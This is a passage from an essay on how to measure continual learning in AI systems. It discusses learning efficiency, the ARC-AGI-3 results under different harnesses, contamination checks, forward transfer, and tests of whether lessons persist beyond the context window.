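| System D | 40 | 42 | 45 | 50 | 60 | 80 |

C reaches a score of 70 by the tenth correction, and D only by the fiftieth. If we draw straight lines between the measured scores, the average is 73.6 for C and 51.4 for D. If the staff ask questions at a steady rate while the system learns, they get about 22 more right answers per hundred questions from C than from D.

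A high starting score raises the area, as learning does. A system that starts at 75 and never improves has an average of 75, which is higher than C's. Subtracting each system's starting score from its average corrects for this, giving 33.6 for C, 11.4 for D and 0 for the system that never improves. If the test gets harder or easier during the run, testers should instead subtract the score of a stateless run at each point.

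The choice of unit can also change which system looks more efficient. Suppose C spends ten hours of computation on each correction, because it writes synthetic examples, and D spends one. C then needs 100 hours to reach a score of 70 and D needs at most 50, even though C needs fewer corrections. A developer can therefore make either system look better by publishing only the curve for corrections or only the curve for computation.

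### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that efficiency of this kind is what intelligence is. He defined a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. Without its weights and its averages over tasks and courses of training, his formula has this form:

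$$\text{efficiency} \sim \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

All three terms are fractions of a solution to the task. Chollet treats the solution as a computer program and measures it by its shortest possible length. Priors are the part of the solution that the system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant information the system takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that a learner can't get from the simplest program that handles the training cases. If a task only repeats its training cases, its generalisation difficulty is near zero, so even perfect performance earns little credit.

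In these terms, the 200 practice databases are priors. Say the difficulty is 0.8 for both the assistant and the analyst. The assistant begins with 0.7 of the solution and takes in another 0.1 from experience, so its efficiency is 0.8/(0.7 + 0.1) = 1. The analyst begins with 0.1 and takes in 0.3, so the analyst's efficiency is 0.8/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2. The analyst is therefore twice as efficient, despite needing three times as much experience.

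I made those fractions up, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. No general procedure can find the shortest program that solves a task, and even a rough estimate is hard to make for a model that has processed much of the internet. Chollet's practical answer is to build tests that require only Core Knowledge, which is psychologists' term for ideas people seem to have from early childhood, such as that objects persist when they move. A system may still bring other priors that help. The makers of his puzzle tests, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, saw signs of this with Google's Gemini 3. In its reasoning, the model correctly matched numbers to the puzzles' colours, although the prompt hadn't explained the colours or mentioned ARC-AGI.

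### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains those tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes their successor, a set of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

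The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested whether the games were different enough. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, they took this as a sign that the games were too similar.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs in a game it has never seen. For each level it finishes, the score is

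$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system took, with a cap slightly above the human level. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%, and with 100 it would score 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. In practice, testers stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions.

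Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. The benchmark therefore measures only how much real experience a model uses, and measures it well. ARC Prize reports the cost of computation separately.

At release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness that connected it to the games.

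### Two scores for one model

The harnesses differ in how much of its own past the model can use. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward during a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for both.

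| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth of the output tokens.

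ARC Prize used a plain harness because human designers can build strategy into a custom one. Researchers at Duke University had supplied some of the strategy in a harness they built around a few public games. In ARC Prize's early tests, that harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. General memory settings, however, don't contain hints about any game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted settings that are available to every customer and that OpenAI did not develop for the benchmark, as long as testers report them and their cost.

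That rule seems sensible. If customers get the version that keeps its reasoning, 99.9% is the better guide to how efficiently the product learns a game of this kind, while 62.7% is better for comparing models. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

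Some of the improvement since March may come from practice. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's result on ARC-AGI-3 with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his results can't show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize doesn't estimate how much practice Astra had on similar games either.

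### Which people set the baseline?

ARC Prize recruited members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco, without selecting for skill at puzzles. Participants attended for 90 minutes and received at least $115, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, but the benchmark's paper reports 486.

The claim that people can solve every game means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. OpenAI estimates that the average participant would score 48% under the benchmark's own rules.

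The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it represents a typical successful player and excludes people who got stuck. On the last level of a hard game, only two people may be included. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline and switched to the median to reduce the effect of luck. Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

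That is strong evidence of efficient learning within a game, but people and models played under different conditions. People saw coloured pictures, while the model received each picture as text. People also brought their own experience of video games, which nobody controlled for. They attempted about nine games in a session, so by the last one they had probably picked up some general habits, such as clicking on everything first. People were also much cheaper, with a basic fee of about $13 per game, compared with about $340 per game for Astra's 99.9% run.

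### What happens after the game

The benchmark does not test whether a system keeps anything it learns for later games. Each game is scored on the system's first encounter with it, and the final score is the average across games. A system could erase everything it learned from each game before starting the next and still score 100%. Astra's result therefore supports the efficiency part of a continual learning claim, but not the persistence or retention parts.

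ARC Prize has some of the data needed for a follow-up test. For its games, it records how many actions first-time players need and estimates the minimum for someone who already knows the rules. Testers could have a system replay the same games a month later and compare it with a fresh copy. If the returning system needed far fewer actions than the fresh copy and came close to the minimum, it would have kept what it learned.

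## How unfamiliar and how varied must the tests be?

A system that masters the games in ARC-AGI-3 has shown that it can learn new rules in one format, but not that it could learn bookkeeping or a hospital's admissions procedure. Developers might call either achievement "general learning", and some use the phrase for achievements more modest than either.

### Three things called generality

Suppose the office assistant has learned that amounts from before 2017 are in cents. If it then correctly answers a question about 2015 that nobody had asked before, it has reused a lesson on a new case of the same task. If it moves on to the company's stock database and immediately checks whether the units changed there too, it has transferred the lesson to a related task. Neither result shows that it could learn to schedule nurses or edit videos. Learning such different tasks would take breadth, the ability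 to learn in many unrelated domains with one unchanged method. Breadth doesn't require lessons from one domain to help in another. A person can learn to drive and then learn Spanish, even though driving doesn't help with Spanish.

| Claim | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | New cases of the same task, with different answers from the practice cases | A copy without the practice |
| Transfer | A different task that shares a known rule or procedure | A copy that starts on the new task directly |
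| Breadth | Learning from the beginning in many unrelated domains | A stateless run in each domain |

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds a weaker case, in which an agent repeats an episode it has already seen or a near copy of it. Testers should remove such copies, since an agent can solve them by looking up its old answer. Results for the agent *CLIN* (2023) depended heavily on which case was tested. In a simulated world of science experiments, CLIN beat an earlier agent by 23 points when both repeated the same task in the same environment. Using its past experience improved CLIN's first attempts by only 4 points in a new environment and by 13 points on new tasks.

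### Making material that no model has seen

A test of learning needs material that the system doesn't already know. Designers have four main ways to get it, and each can fail.

| Material | Example | How the model may know or guess it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented conventions | A database with disguised column names and mixed currencies | Designers tend to invent rules that resemble real ones |
| Rare or constructed languages | Translation from Kalamang | The grammar book may be online, and names and loanwords give clues |
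| Recent facts | News from after the model's training | Many events are predictable, and developers may have added newer data |
| Private records | One company's order history | The records are secret, but the software behind them may be a standard product |

A model can sometimes guess even recent facts, which look safest because no model can have read about an event before it happened. For example, a model trained until March can often guess who won the league in May if one team was already fifteen points ahead. Similarly, a low translation score doesn't necessarily show any knowledge of the language. The model in the Sieve experiments scored 15.9 for Kalamang before it was trained on the grammar.

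Test designers also disguise existing material. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave agents well-known datasets under neutral names. This stops an agent from recognising a dataset by its name, though the agent might still recognise its columns or values.

### A pre-test for prior knowledge

Any of these methods can fail, so testers should try the material on the system before it has learned anything. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms and planning trips. The benchmark tests whether an agent can write itself a useful "skill", a document with instructions for a kind of task. The researchers had an agent without a skill attempt every case ten times, and required a pass rate of at most 50%. They also checked that an agent with instructions written by people could pass each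 case at least once, because otherwise a task that was too hard would look unfamiliar.

The 50% limit is loose. A case that the agent really passes 60% of the time has about a 37% chance of meeting it. With a limit of one pass in ten, that chance would be less than 1 in 500. But most of the tasks were much harder than the limit required, and the agent without skills averaged 10.2%.

But even a strict limit on first attempts can miss knowledge that the model has and doesn't use. Zhong and colleagues compared four ways of writing skills. In the simplest, the model read the task and one example, then wrote its instructions without trying the task. The agent's accuracy with these instructions was 30.4%, averaged over the six models that wrote them. When the model could also try the task and revise its instructions, accuracy was 31.1%. Nearly all of the improvement over 10.2% therefore came before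 the model had tried the task. The model seems to have needed only to write down useful things it already knew.

A better pre-test would give the untrained system that opportunity. For the office database, testers could let the assistant read the column names, write down its guesses and plan its approach, then try each test question ten times. They should also ask it what "st2" means. If it says "returned" in three tries out of ten, that column is a poor test of learning. Testers should discard the notes afterwards, or give the same notes to both the stateful and the stateless run.

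### Benchmarks built from known skills

SkillLearnBench takes its tasks from a list of skills that people already use with AI agents. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, also started from known skills: 22 in the database language SQL, 29 commands for operating a computer, and a handful of operations for searching a network of facts. A list like this makes it possible to calculate how closely two tasks are related. If one task uses four skills, another uses two, and they share two, the shared proportions are 0.5 and 1. The researchers take the harmonic mean:

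$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

The disadvantage of testing widely used skills is that they are also widely documented. On the database tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 19% of the time with no earlier examples, 41% with one and 78% with 64. Qwen2.5 7B, a model of about the same size, started at 74% without examples and never got above 76%. SQL is decades old and common on the web, so the examples may have taught Llama mainly what form its answers should take, even though its improvement looks like fast learning. A run with an irrelevant history would have helped to show whether they did.

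Zheng and colleagues also left out the shorter computer-operation tasks after early trials showed that past examples hardly helped with them. That is reasonable for comparing memory methods with each other, but a benchmark whose tasks were selected this way can't show how often memory helps.

SkillLearnBench checks for prior knowledge better and separates practice from testing more clearly. The model writes its skill from one case, and the agent uses it on that case and several others with different data. Accuracy on the other cases was about the same as on the original, which is good evidence that the skills weren't just copies of one answer. The agent scored 74.5% with instructions written by people, so the model's skills were still far from complete. In the category that included sorting files and running a temperature simulation, all four methods did worse on average than the agent did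 with no skill (16.7%). Both benchmarks are useful tests of reuse, but neither gives much support to a claim about unfamiliar domains.

### Using a new fact

A test can use material that is completely new to a system and still measure only whether the system can repeat what it was told. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests more than repetition. An automatic process writes the benchmark's questions from three changing sources: news events, changes to open-source software, and the histories of individual users. Testers can run the process again once models can answer the old questions.

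The questions fall into six families. Suppose an assistant learns that the company moved its returns desk from Lyon to Ghent in May. Invented questions about that fact show what each family requires.

| Family | Question or request | What the assistant needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Where did the returns desk move in May? | Repeat the fact |
| Temporal update | Where should I send a return today? | Stop using the old answer |
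| Indirect reference | What does the site that replaced Lyon handle? | Work out that this means Ghent |
| Several steps | In which country is the returns desk? | Combine the fact with older knowledge |
| Implicit relevance | Write a label for this broken lamp | Use the fact without being asked about it |
| Awareness of gaps | Who manages the Ghent site? | Recognise that it doesn't know |

The researchers found systematic failures both in systems that retrieve new information from a store and in systems that train on it. In the lamp example, a retrieval system's search for notes about broken lamps may miss the note about Ghent because the two have few words in common. The fact would then have no effect on the label, even though it is stored in full.

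Developers should report results for the six families separately. An assistant that scores 100% on repeating facts and 0% on recognising gaps has the same average on those two families as one that scores 50% on both. The first would be much riskier to use, because it would confidently name a manager for Ghent without having been told who it is.

### Forward transfer

For a claim about related tasks, researchers often measure forward transfer, the help that earlier learning gives with later tasks. With T tasks in a sequence, one common definition is

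$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left(a_t - b_t\right)$$

Here $a_t$ is the score on task t after the system has learned the earlier tasks but before it trains on task t. The baseline $b_t$ is the score of an untrained copy. For a language model, "untrained" means the copy has had its normal pre-training but no experience of this sequence. The sum leaves out the first task because nothing comes before it.

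Suppose the assistant learns the orders database and then moves through three others.

| | Stock | Payroll | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the earlier databases, before training on this one | 58 | 35 | 36 |
| Untrained copy | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Difference | +18 | −15 | +6 |

Forward transfer averages (18 − 15 + 6)/3 = +3 points, but it is −15 on payroll. Payroll has always used euros, yet the assistant assumes that the 2017 change applies there too and divides every older salary by 100. This is negative transfer, in which earlier learning makes a later task harder. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends reporting both the average and how often negative transfer happens, which in this example is on one task in three.

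*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tested an agent in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The agent had fixed weights and stored its experience in an external memory. It practised 200 tasks of the form "put X in Y", then 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y". When it stored complete records of its actions, it succeeded on 71.0% of test cases for the second kind of task, compared with 80.5% for an agent that had practised only that kind. The records from the first kind of task showed objects being picked up and put down without being washed.

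The earlier practice lowered success by 26.1 points on the cases that the agent couldn't solve without memory, but raised it by 4.6 points on those it could already solve. When the agent stored short general lessons instead of full records, the earlier practice raised success from 65.5% to 72.0%. That is better transfer, but 72.0% is still below the 80.5% that full records gave without any earlier practice. A developer who quoted only the transfer figure would therefore recommend the method with the lower best score. The test set had just 100 cases, so chance may account for part of these differences, though transfer was again negative for full records and positive for lessons in a second environment.

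Hu and colleagues measured the agent's performance after it had practised the second task, while the formula above uses its score before that practice. A system that starts badly because of old habits and then recovers would show negative transfer by the formula but no negative transfer by their measure. Both measures can be useful, so researchers should state which one they used.

### Controlling how tasks are related

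Transfer is possible only if an earlier task contains something that a later one needs. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two kinds of task sequence for coding, research and language problems. In the "compositional" sequences, later tasks are designed to reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In the "naive" sequences, earlier work is not guaranteed to be useful.

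The benchmark measures three things. Scores on the first pass through the tasks show plasticity, meaning how much the agent improves as it goes along. To measure stability, the testers then freeze the memory, so that the agent can read it but not add to it, and test whether the agent can still use what it stored. Scores on tasks kept out of the sequence show whether the lessons generalise.

The naive sequences barely separated good memory designs from bad ones, while the compositional sequences separated them more clearly on plasticity. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can happen. One memory keeps 90% of useful lessons and another keeps 30%, and a relevant lesson raises the chance of passing a task by 20 percentage points. If every task has a relevant earlier lesson, the memories add 18 and 6 points, a difference of 12. If only one task in ten has one, they add 1.8 and 0.6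 points, a difference of 1.2. With 400 tasks for each memory, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 5 points, so the better memory would stand out only in the first case.

Naive sequences are still useful for testing whether a large store of mostly irrelevant notes does harm. A buyer needs to know this because offices don't arrange their work so that each job prepares the assistant for the next. Shu and colleagues found that memory often gave little benefit on naive sequences and on the held-out tasks, and sometimes made performance worse. A compositional sequence shows whether an agent can use a lesson when one is available. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) relates its tasks even more closely, giving agents two related basic tasks before each advanced one.

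A good sequence also includes a task where a lesson from earlier tasks is wrong. Qin and colleagues included such a task in their benchmark, which gives agents series of related machine learning problems. In one series, agents look for equations that become simpler after a change of variables. A control task breaks the symmetry that helped in the other tasks, so an agent has to check the lesson before applying it.

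In a comparison of stateful and stateless runs, agents usually had 30 minutes per problem. A quarter of the way through, the stateful agents led by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. At the deadline, their average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

Some of the early lead may have little to do with machine learning. With experience, Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner and gained 21.3 points in efficiency, one of the largest gains. The efficiency measure is zero until the first valid solution, so if that solution scores 0.7, producing it 9.2 minutes earlier in a 30-minute task adds 0.7 × 9.2/30, or about 21 points. Knowing how to set up the files and submit an answer could account for a gain of that size. Qin and colleagues also gave agents either relevant or shuffled lessons, and found that the relevant ones changed how agents began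 and searched but didn't consistently improve their final results.

### How many domains make a system general?

Benchmarks that cover several domains give good reason not to generalise from a single domain. *ContinualSkillBench* has five domains with 100 linked tasks each, and the benefit of working through the tasks in order varied substantially between domains and between models. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) observes that most memory systems are tuned to one kind of use, such as long chats. Across five kinds of use, it compared eight memory systems with an agent that simply managed its own text files, and that agent ranked best overall.

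The number of domains needed depends on the claim. Suppose a method really works in a share p of all the domains that a developer has in mind. If outsiders draw n of them at random, the chance that it works in every one is $p^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the smallest share that a perfect record supports with 95% confidence:

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a method works in three out of three domains tested, that supports a claim that it works in at least 37% of domains. Twelve out of twelve supports 78%, and it takes 29 out of 29 to support 90%. Ten out of twelve would still support a claim of slightly more than half. A dozen domains therefore seems a reasonable minimum for calling a method general, and a developer who says that it can learn almost any office job should expect to need about thirty. A method should count as working in a domain only if it shows a reliable gain over a stateless run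 there. The developer should publish every domain's result, because a large gain in one domain can raise the average enough to hide failures in others.

This calculation holds only if the developer doesn't choose the domains. A developer who tries forty and reports the best twelve can report a perfect record for a method that usually fails. The developer should first say what the claim covers, for example by naming a published list of occupations, and finalize the method. Outsiders should then choose domains from that list and test the system on material the developer hasn't seen. Having professionals write the tasks also helps. In *Continual Learning Exam*, they cover 89 job roles, so the benchmark's twelve domains reflect a wide range of real work. By comparison, LifelongAgentBench's three environments all require short formal commands with answers that a computer can check. They differ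 enough to be useful, but are arguably too similar to count as three independent domains.

Tuning the method for each domain defeats the claim even if the domains are chosen fairly. Suppose a developer tries ten memory settings in every domain and keeps the one with the best test score. If none of them helps and chance moves each score by about 3 points, the best of the ten will still look about 4.6 points better than no memory, on average. Testing the chosen setting on fresh tasks removes this false gain. The larger problem remains, because the person who tunes the assistant does part of its learning. If someone has to look at the hospital's records, decide that the assistant should store its notes by patient, and rewrite its instructions, a company that bought the assistant would also need someone to do that work.

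*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) automates tuning. An AI agent searched for memory designs and selected the best one separately for each of four game environments. The selected designs raised the average success rate by 12.8% compared with using no memory. None of those designs is a general method, but the search could be one if it ran unchanged in domains that its makers didn't choose. An account of the system's experience would then have to include the practice games and computation that the search used in each new domain.

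## What shows that learning lasts beyond the context window?

Even a very general method is of limited use if its lessons disappear when the session ends. To test whether the office assistant will still apply the rule about cents and euros next month, testers first have to remove the correction from its context window.

### A test with an empty context

The basic test has six steps.

1. Before the lesson, ask the assistant questions that depend on the rule, such as total sales for 2015, and record its score.
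2. Teach it the rule through ordinary work, then test it at once with new questions.
3. End the session and open a new one with an empty context window. The assistant now has only what it saved, whether in notes or in its weights.
4. Let a few weeks pass, and give it other work during that time.
5. Ask new questions that depend on the rule, without mentioning the lesson. "What did we sell in 2015?" is a fair question, but "Do you remember what we said about cents?" is a reminder.
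6. Give the same questions to a reset copy, which has no trace of the lesson.

The gain is again the assistant's score minus the reset copy's, now measured at a later date. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also recommends this comparison.

Testers reset the assistant by deleting its notes, stopping it from reading them, or restoring the weights it had before the lesson. They can also give another copy the full transcript of the lesson in its context window. If the assistant does better with its notes than that copy with the transcript, the benefit of the notes comes from more than the extra text they supply.

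### Histories that fit in the window

A system can pass many memory benchmarks without the third step. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana et al., 2024) introduced LoCoMo, the standard benchmark for long conversations. It consists of dialogues between two speakers, with questions about what they said. According to *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), the ten dialogues in common use average about 17,390 tokens, and the longest has 21,014. A context window of one million tokens could hold all ten more than five times over.

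One of the dialogues covers eight months of the speakers' lives. But a model can receive the whole dialogue in a single prompt and answer a question seconds later, so it could score well without any lasting memory. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) reports that simple file operations reached 74% on LoCoMo, matching or beating sophisticated memory systems.

One remedy is to shrink the context window until the history no longer fits, as *Organize then Retrieve* (2026) did by limiting it to 10,000 tokens. *MemMachine* (2026), which presents a memory system, argues that such systems beat a model given the whole history even when it fits, because models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts. If that is right, memory systems help models use long texts. To show that learning lasts, testers would still have to withhold the transcript and make the system answer from what it had saved.

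### Time and interference

Remembering a lesson for a month is less impressive in an AI system than in a person. People forget things over a month, but a text file doesn't change, and neither do weights that nobody trains in the meantime. Time by itself matters only if the software deletes old notes or gives them lower priority as they age.

Doing other work during the month makes the test much harder. Each new note is one more that the assistant could retrieve instead of the old lesson when it searches its files, and each round of retraining changes the weights that hold that lesson. The work should resemble the lesson, because two thousand questions about another company's database, where amounts are in dollars, are more likely to cause confusion than two thousand requests for poems.

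*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore treats delay and interference as separate quantities. The share of the gain that survives is

$$\frac{\Delta(d, m)}{\Delta^0}$$

where $\Delta^0$ is the gain right after the lesson and $\Delta(d, m)$ is the gain after a delay d and an amount m of other work. If there was no gain to begin with, the ratio has no meaning, because the system failed to learn and had nothing to retain.

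Suppose the assistant scores 80 right after the lesson and a reset copy scores 50, so the initial gain is 30 points. Testers then try four conditions, each on a separate copy.

| Time since the lesson | No other work | 2,000 questions about other databases |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Score 80, keeps 100% | Score 63, keeps 43% |
| Four weeks | Score 79, keeps 97% | Score 62, keeps 40% |

The four weeks barely reduce the gain, but the other work removes more than half of it. A developer who published only the lower left cell could truthfully say that after a month the assistant retains 97% of what it learned.

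More experience of the same kind can undo a gain. In an experiment in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, the memory system Mem0 stored lessons from practice dialogues about research ideas and took the same 50-question test at several points. It was 7.1 points ahead of the reset condition after 64 dialogues, but 10.4 points behind after 128 and 13.9 points behind after 256. Mem0 wasn't short of space, since it never filled half of its allowed storage. Pooling these runs with a second set reduced the early lead to 3.2 points, so that lead is uncertain, but the later deficit remained above 10 points. A test that stopped after 64 dialogues would have missed this deficit.

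### Four gates

A lesson can fail to help for several reasons, and the final score doesn't show which. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides the path from lesson to result into four gates.

| Gate | What has to happen | How the assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | The lesson still exists | A clean-up deleted the note about cents |
| Access | The lesson reaches the current decision | A search for "2015 sales" returns other notes |
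| Use | The lesson influences the answer | The note is in the window, but the assistant adds up the amounts unconverted |
| Effect | The answer gets better | The assistant also divides amounts from 2018 by 100 |

The paper proposes that the least reliable gate limits the result. Suppose the assistant preserves 99% of its lessons, finds 95% of those when it needs them, uses half of what it finds, and benefits 95% of the time it uses one. Then about 45% of its lessons help (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.95). Perfect preservation would add less than half a percentage point, whereas using 90% of what it finds would raise the total to 80%. Storing more notes can even make the result worse by making the right one harder to find.

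AI systems often seem to have more trouble using a remembered fact than recalling it. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) tested whether systems that play a character in long dialogues act on what they know about that character. In a sample of 100 failures, the needed fact was missing from the model's input in 36 cases and present but unused in 64. Even the best memory system scored 20.1 points lower on using facts in dialogue than on answering direct questions about them.

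Memory can also make an agent fail at tasks it could solve without memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested five memory systems on 76 programming tasks that an agent without memory had solved three times out of three. The researchers traced 115 failures to memory. Typically, the agent had followed an old solution without checking whether it suited the new task.

### Remembering a mistake and repeating it

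A system can pass a memory test and still repeat the same mistake, because it can have access to a fact without using it. Suppose someone asks the assistant in a new session, "What unit did we use for amounts before 2017?" It correctly answers "cents". An hour later a manager asks for total sales in 2015, and the assistant reports a figure a hundred times too high. A recall test would count the first answer as a success but wouldn't check whether the assistant uses the fact when it calculates sales.

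Something similar happens in real programming. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) had an agent retry bugs that it had failed to fix. The share of retries in which the agent edited a source file rose by 17.1 percentage points when it had a history of the failed attempt. But none of the forms of memory tested made it better at choosing where to edit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing their data, so it is only suggestive.

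Most LoCoMo questions are of the first kind. Of the 1,540 questions that researchers commonly use, *ContextFact* (2026) counts 841 that ask for a single fact. Others combine several facts or ask about dates, and only 96 require background knowledge as well. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives the human score as 87.9% and cites a self-reported 91.6% for Mem0. The two scores may have been graded differently, but even if a system beat people under the same grading, that would show only that it was good at looking things up.

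LoCoMo also has a set of trick questions about things the speakers never said. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) excluded them because a system gets full marks for replying that no information is available. They make up 434 of the 1,935 questions that don't involve images, so a system that had lost every dialogue and always gave that reply would score about 22%.

Newer tests come closer to the manager's question. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) places a constraint early in a conversation and later creates a situation where it applies, worded so differently that a search for similar text is unlikely to connect the two. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether systems learn from feedback. It distinguishes declarative memory, which holds facts, from procedural memory, or knowledge of how to do a task well. A language model plays the user and comments on a system's answers to practice tasks.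 The system then gets new tasks from the same 11 datasets, which include legal and academic work as well as LoCoMo.

None of the three advanced memory systems that Ai and colleagues tested, including Mem0, consistently beat a plain search over the stored text. But on the LoCoMo questions alone, all three did better than a simple keyword search. The researchers think the systems had no consistent advantage because they treat all input as facts to look up, so they store "your last summary was too long" as just another fact about the past. The tests used small models, and the simulated user had access to the grading criteria, which probably made its comments more useful than those of real customers. MemoryBench also doesn't vary the delay or the amount of unrelated work, so it is a better test of use than of persistence.

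### Must the learning be in the weights?

If an assistant passed the six-step test with a folder of notes, some researchers would still deny that it had learned. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls "in-context learning" a misnomer if learning requires permanently updating the system. The same objection can be made to notes, because a note is permanent but changes the model's behaviour only when it is loaded back into the context window.

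The best argument for storing what a system learns in its weights, rather than in notes, concerns skill. After thousands of queries, an analyst doesn't look up a rule before each one, and she notices that a total seems wrong before she can say why. Notes can help only if someone can put the lesson into words and the system finds those words at the right time. Knowledge in the weights is available for every answer without a search, and it may carry over to cases that look nothing like the original. Asawa expects weight-based methods to prove better in the long run, although he thinks the alternatives still have a year or two of easy progress left. He would even train models from scratch to be good learners.

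*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues instead that learning after release doesn't strictly require changes to the weights. A store of notes can grow without a larger model. People can read a note, see where it came from, correct it and restore an old version. Removing a single fact from a network's weights is much harder, and each update risks damaging other abilities. An agent can also save a program as a note, such as one that converts the old amounts correctly, and run it whenever it needs to. This weakens the claim that stored notes can't build skill.

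Undoing a note takes more than telling the agent that the note is wrong. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had saved users' false claims. When a user took the claim back in conversation, the failure rate on later tasks in the same domain fell from 36.3% to 33.6% for one agent. Two rounds of explicit memory editing lowered that agent's overall failure rate from 35.3% to 29.9%, about the same as when claims lasted only one session. Even then, 75% of the saved claims were still in the notes. The researchers could count the remaining claims because they were stored as notes, which would be very difficult if they were stored in the model's weights.

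A third view, taken by Continual Learning Bench, is that only behaviour matters. The benchmark lets a system keep information in any form as long as its results improve. Employers judge people similarly, and few would object to a good analyst who kept a notebook. This seems the right standard for deciding whether learning has lasted. But no test covers every situation, and knowing how a system retains what it learns helps testers decide which situations to include. If it relies on notes, they should try questions that share no words with the lesson. If it retrains itself, they should check whether its unrelated abilities have got worse.

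The first two views predict different results on at least four tests.

| Test | Prediction from the case for weights | Prediction from the case for notes |
|---|---|---|
| A task that shares no words with the lesson | A retrained system applies the lesson, and a system with notes misses it | Good organisation lets the system find the note |
| A store that grows from 100 to 100,000 notes, with the same limit on reading | Notes help less and less | Good indexing keeps them useful |
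| A skill that is hard to describe, such as a house style | Only retraining reaches an expert's level | Saved examples and programs are enough |
| Withdrawal of one lesson | Another update removes it with little damage | Only notes allow a clean removal |

The behavioural view doesn't predict a winner on any of them. The two views differ on whether a system that passes all four with notes has learned, but no experiment can settle that because it depends on what "learning" means. Existing benchmarks don't settle the other predictions. Plain context did best on Continual Learning Bench, for example, but none of the systems tested there changed its weights.

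### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared both kinds of method in July. It tested eight, mostly on the small model Qwen3-8B.

- GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone and improve written instructions.
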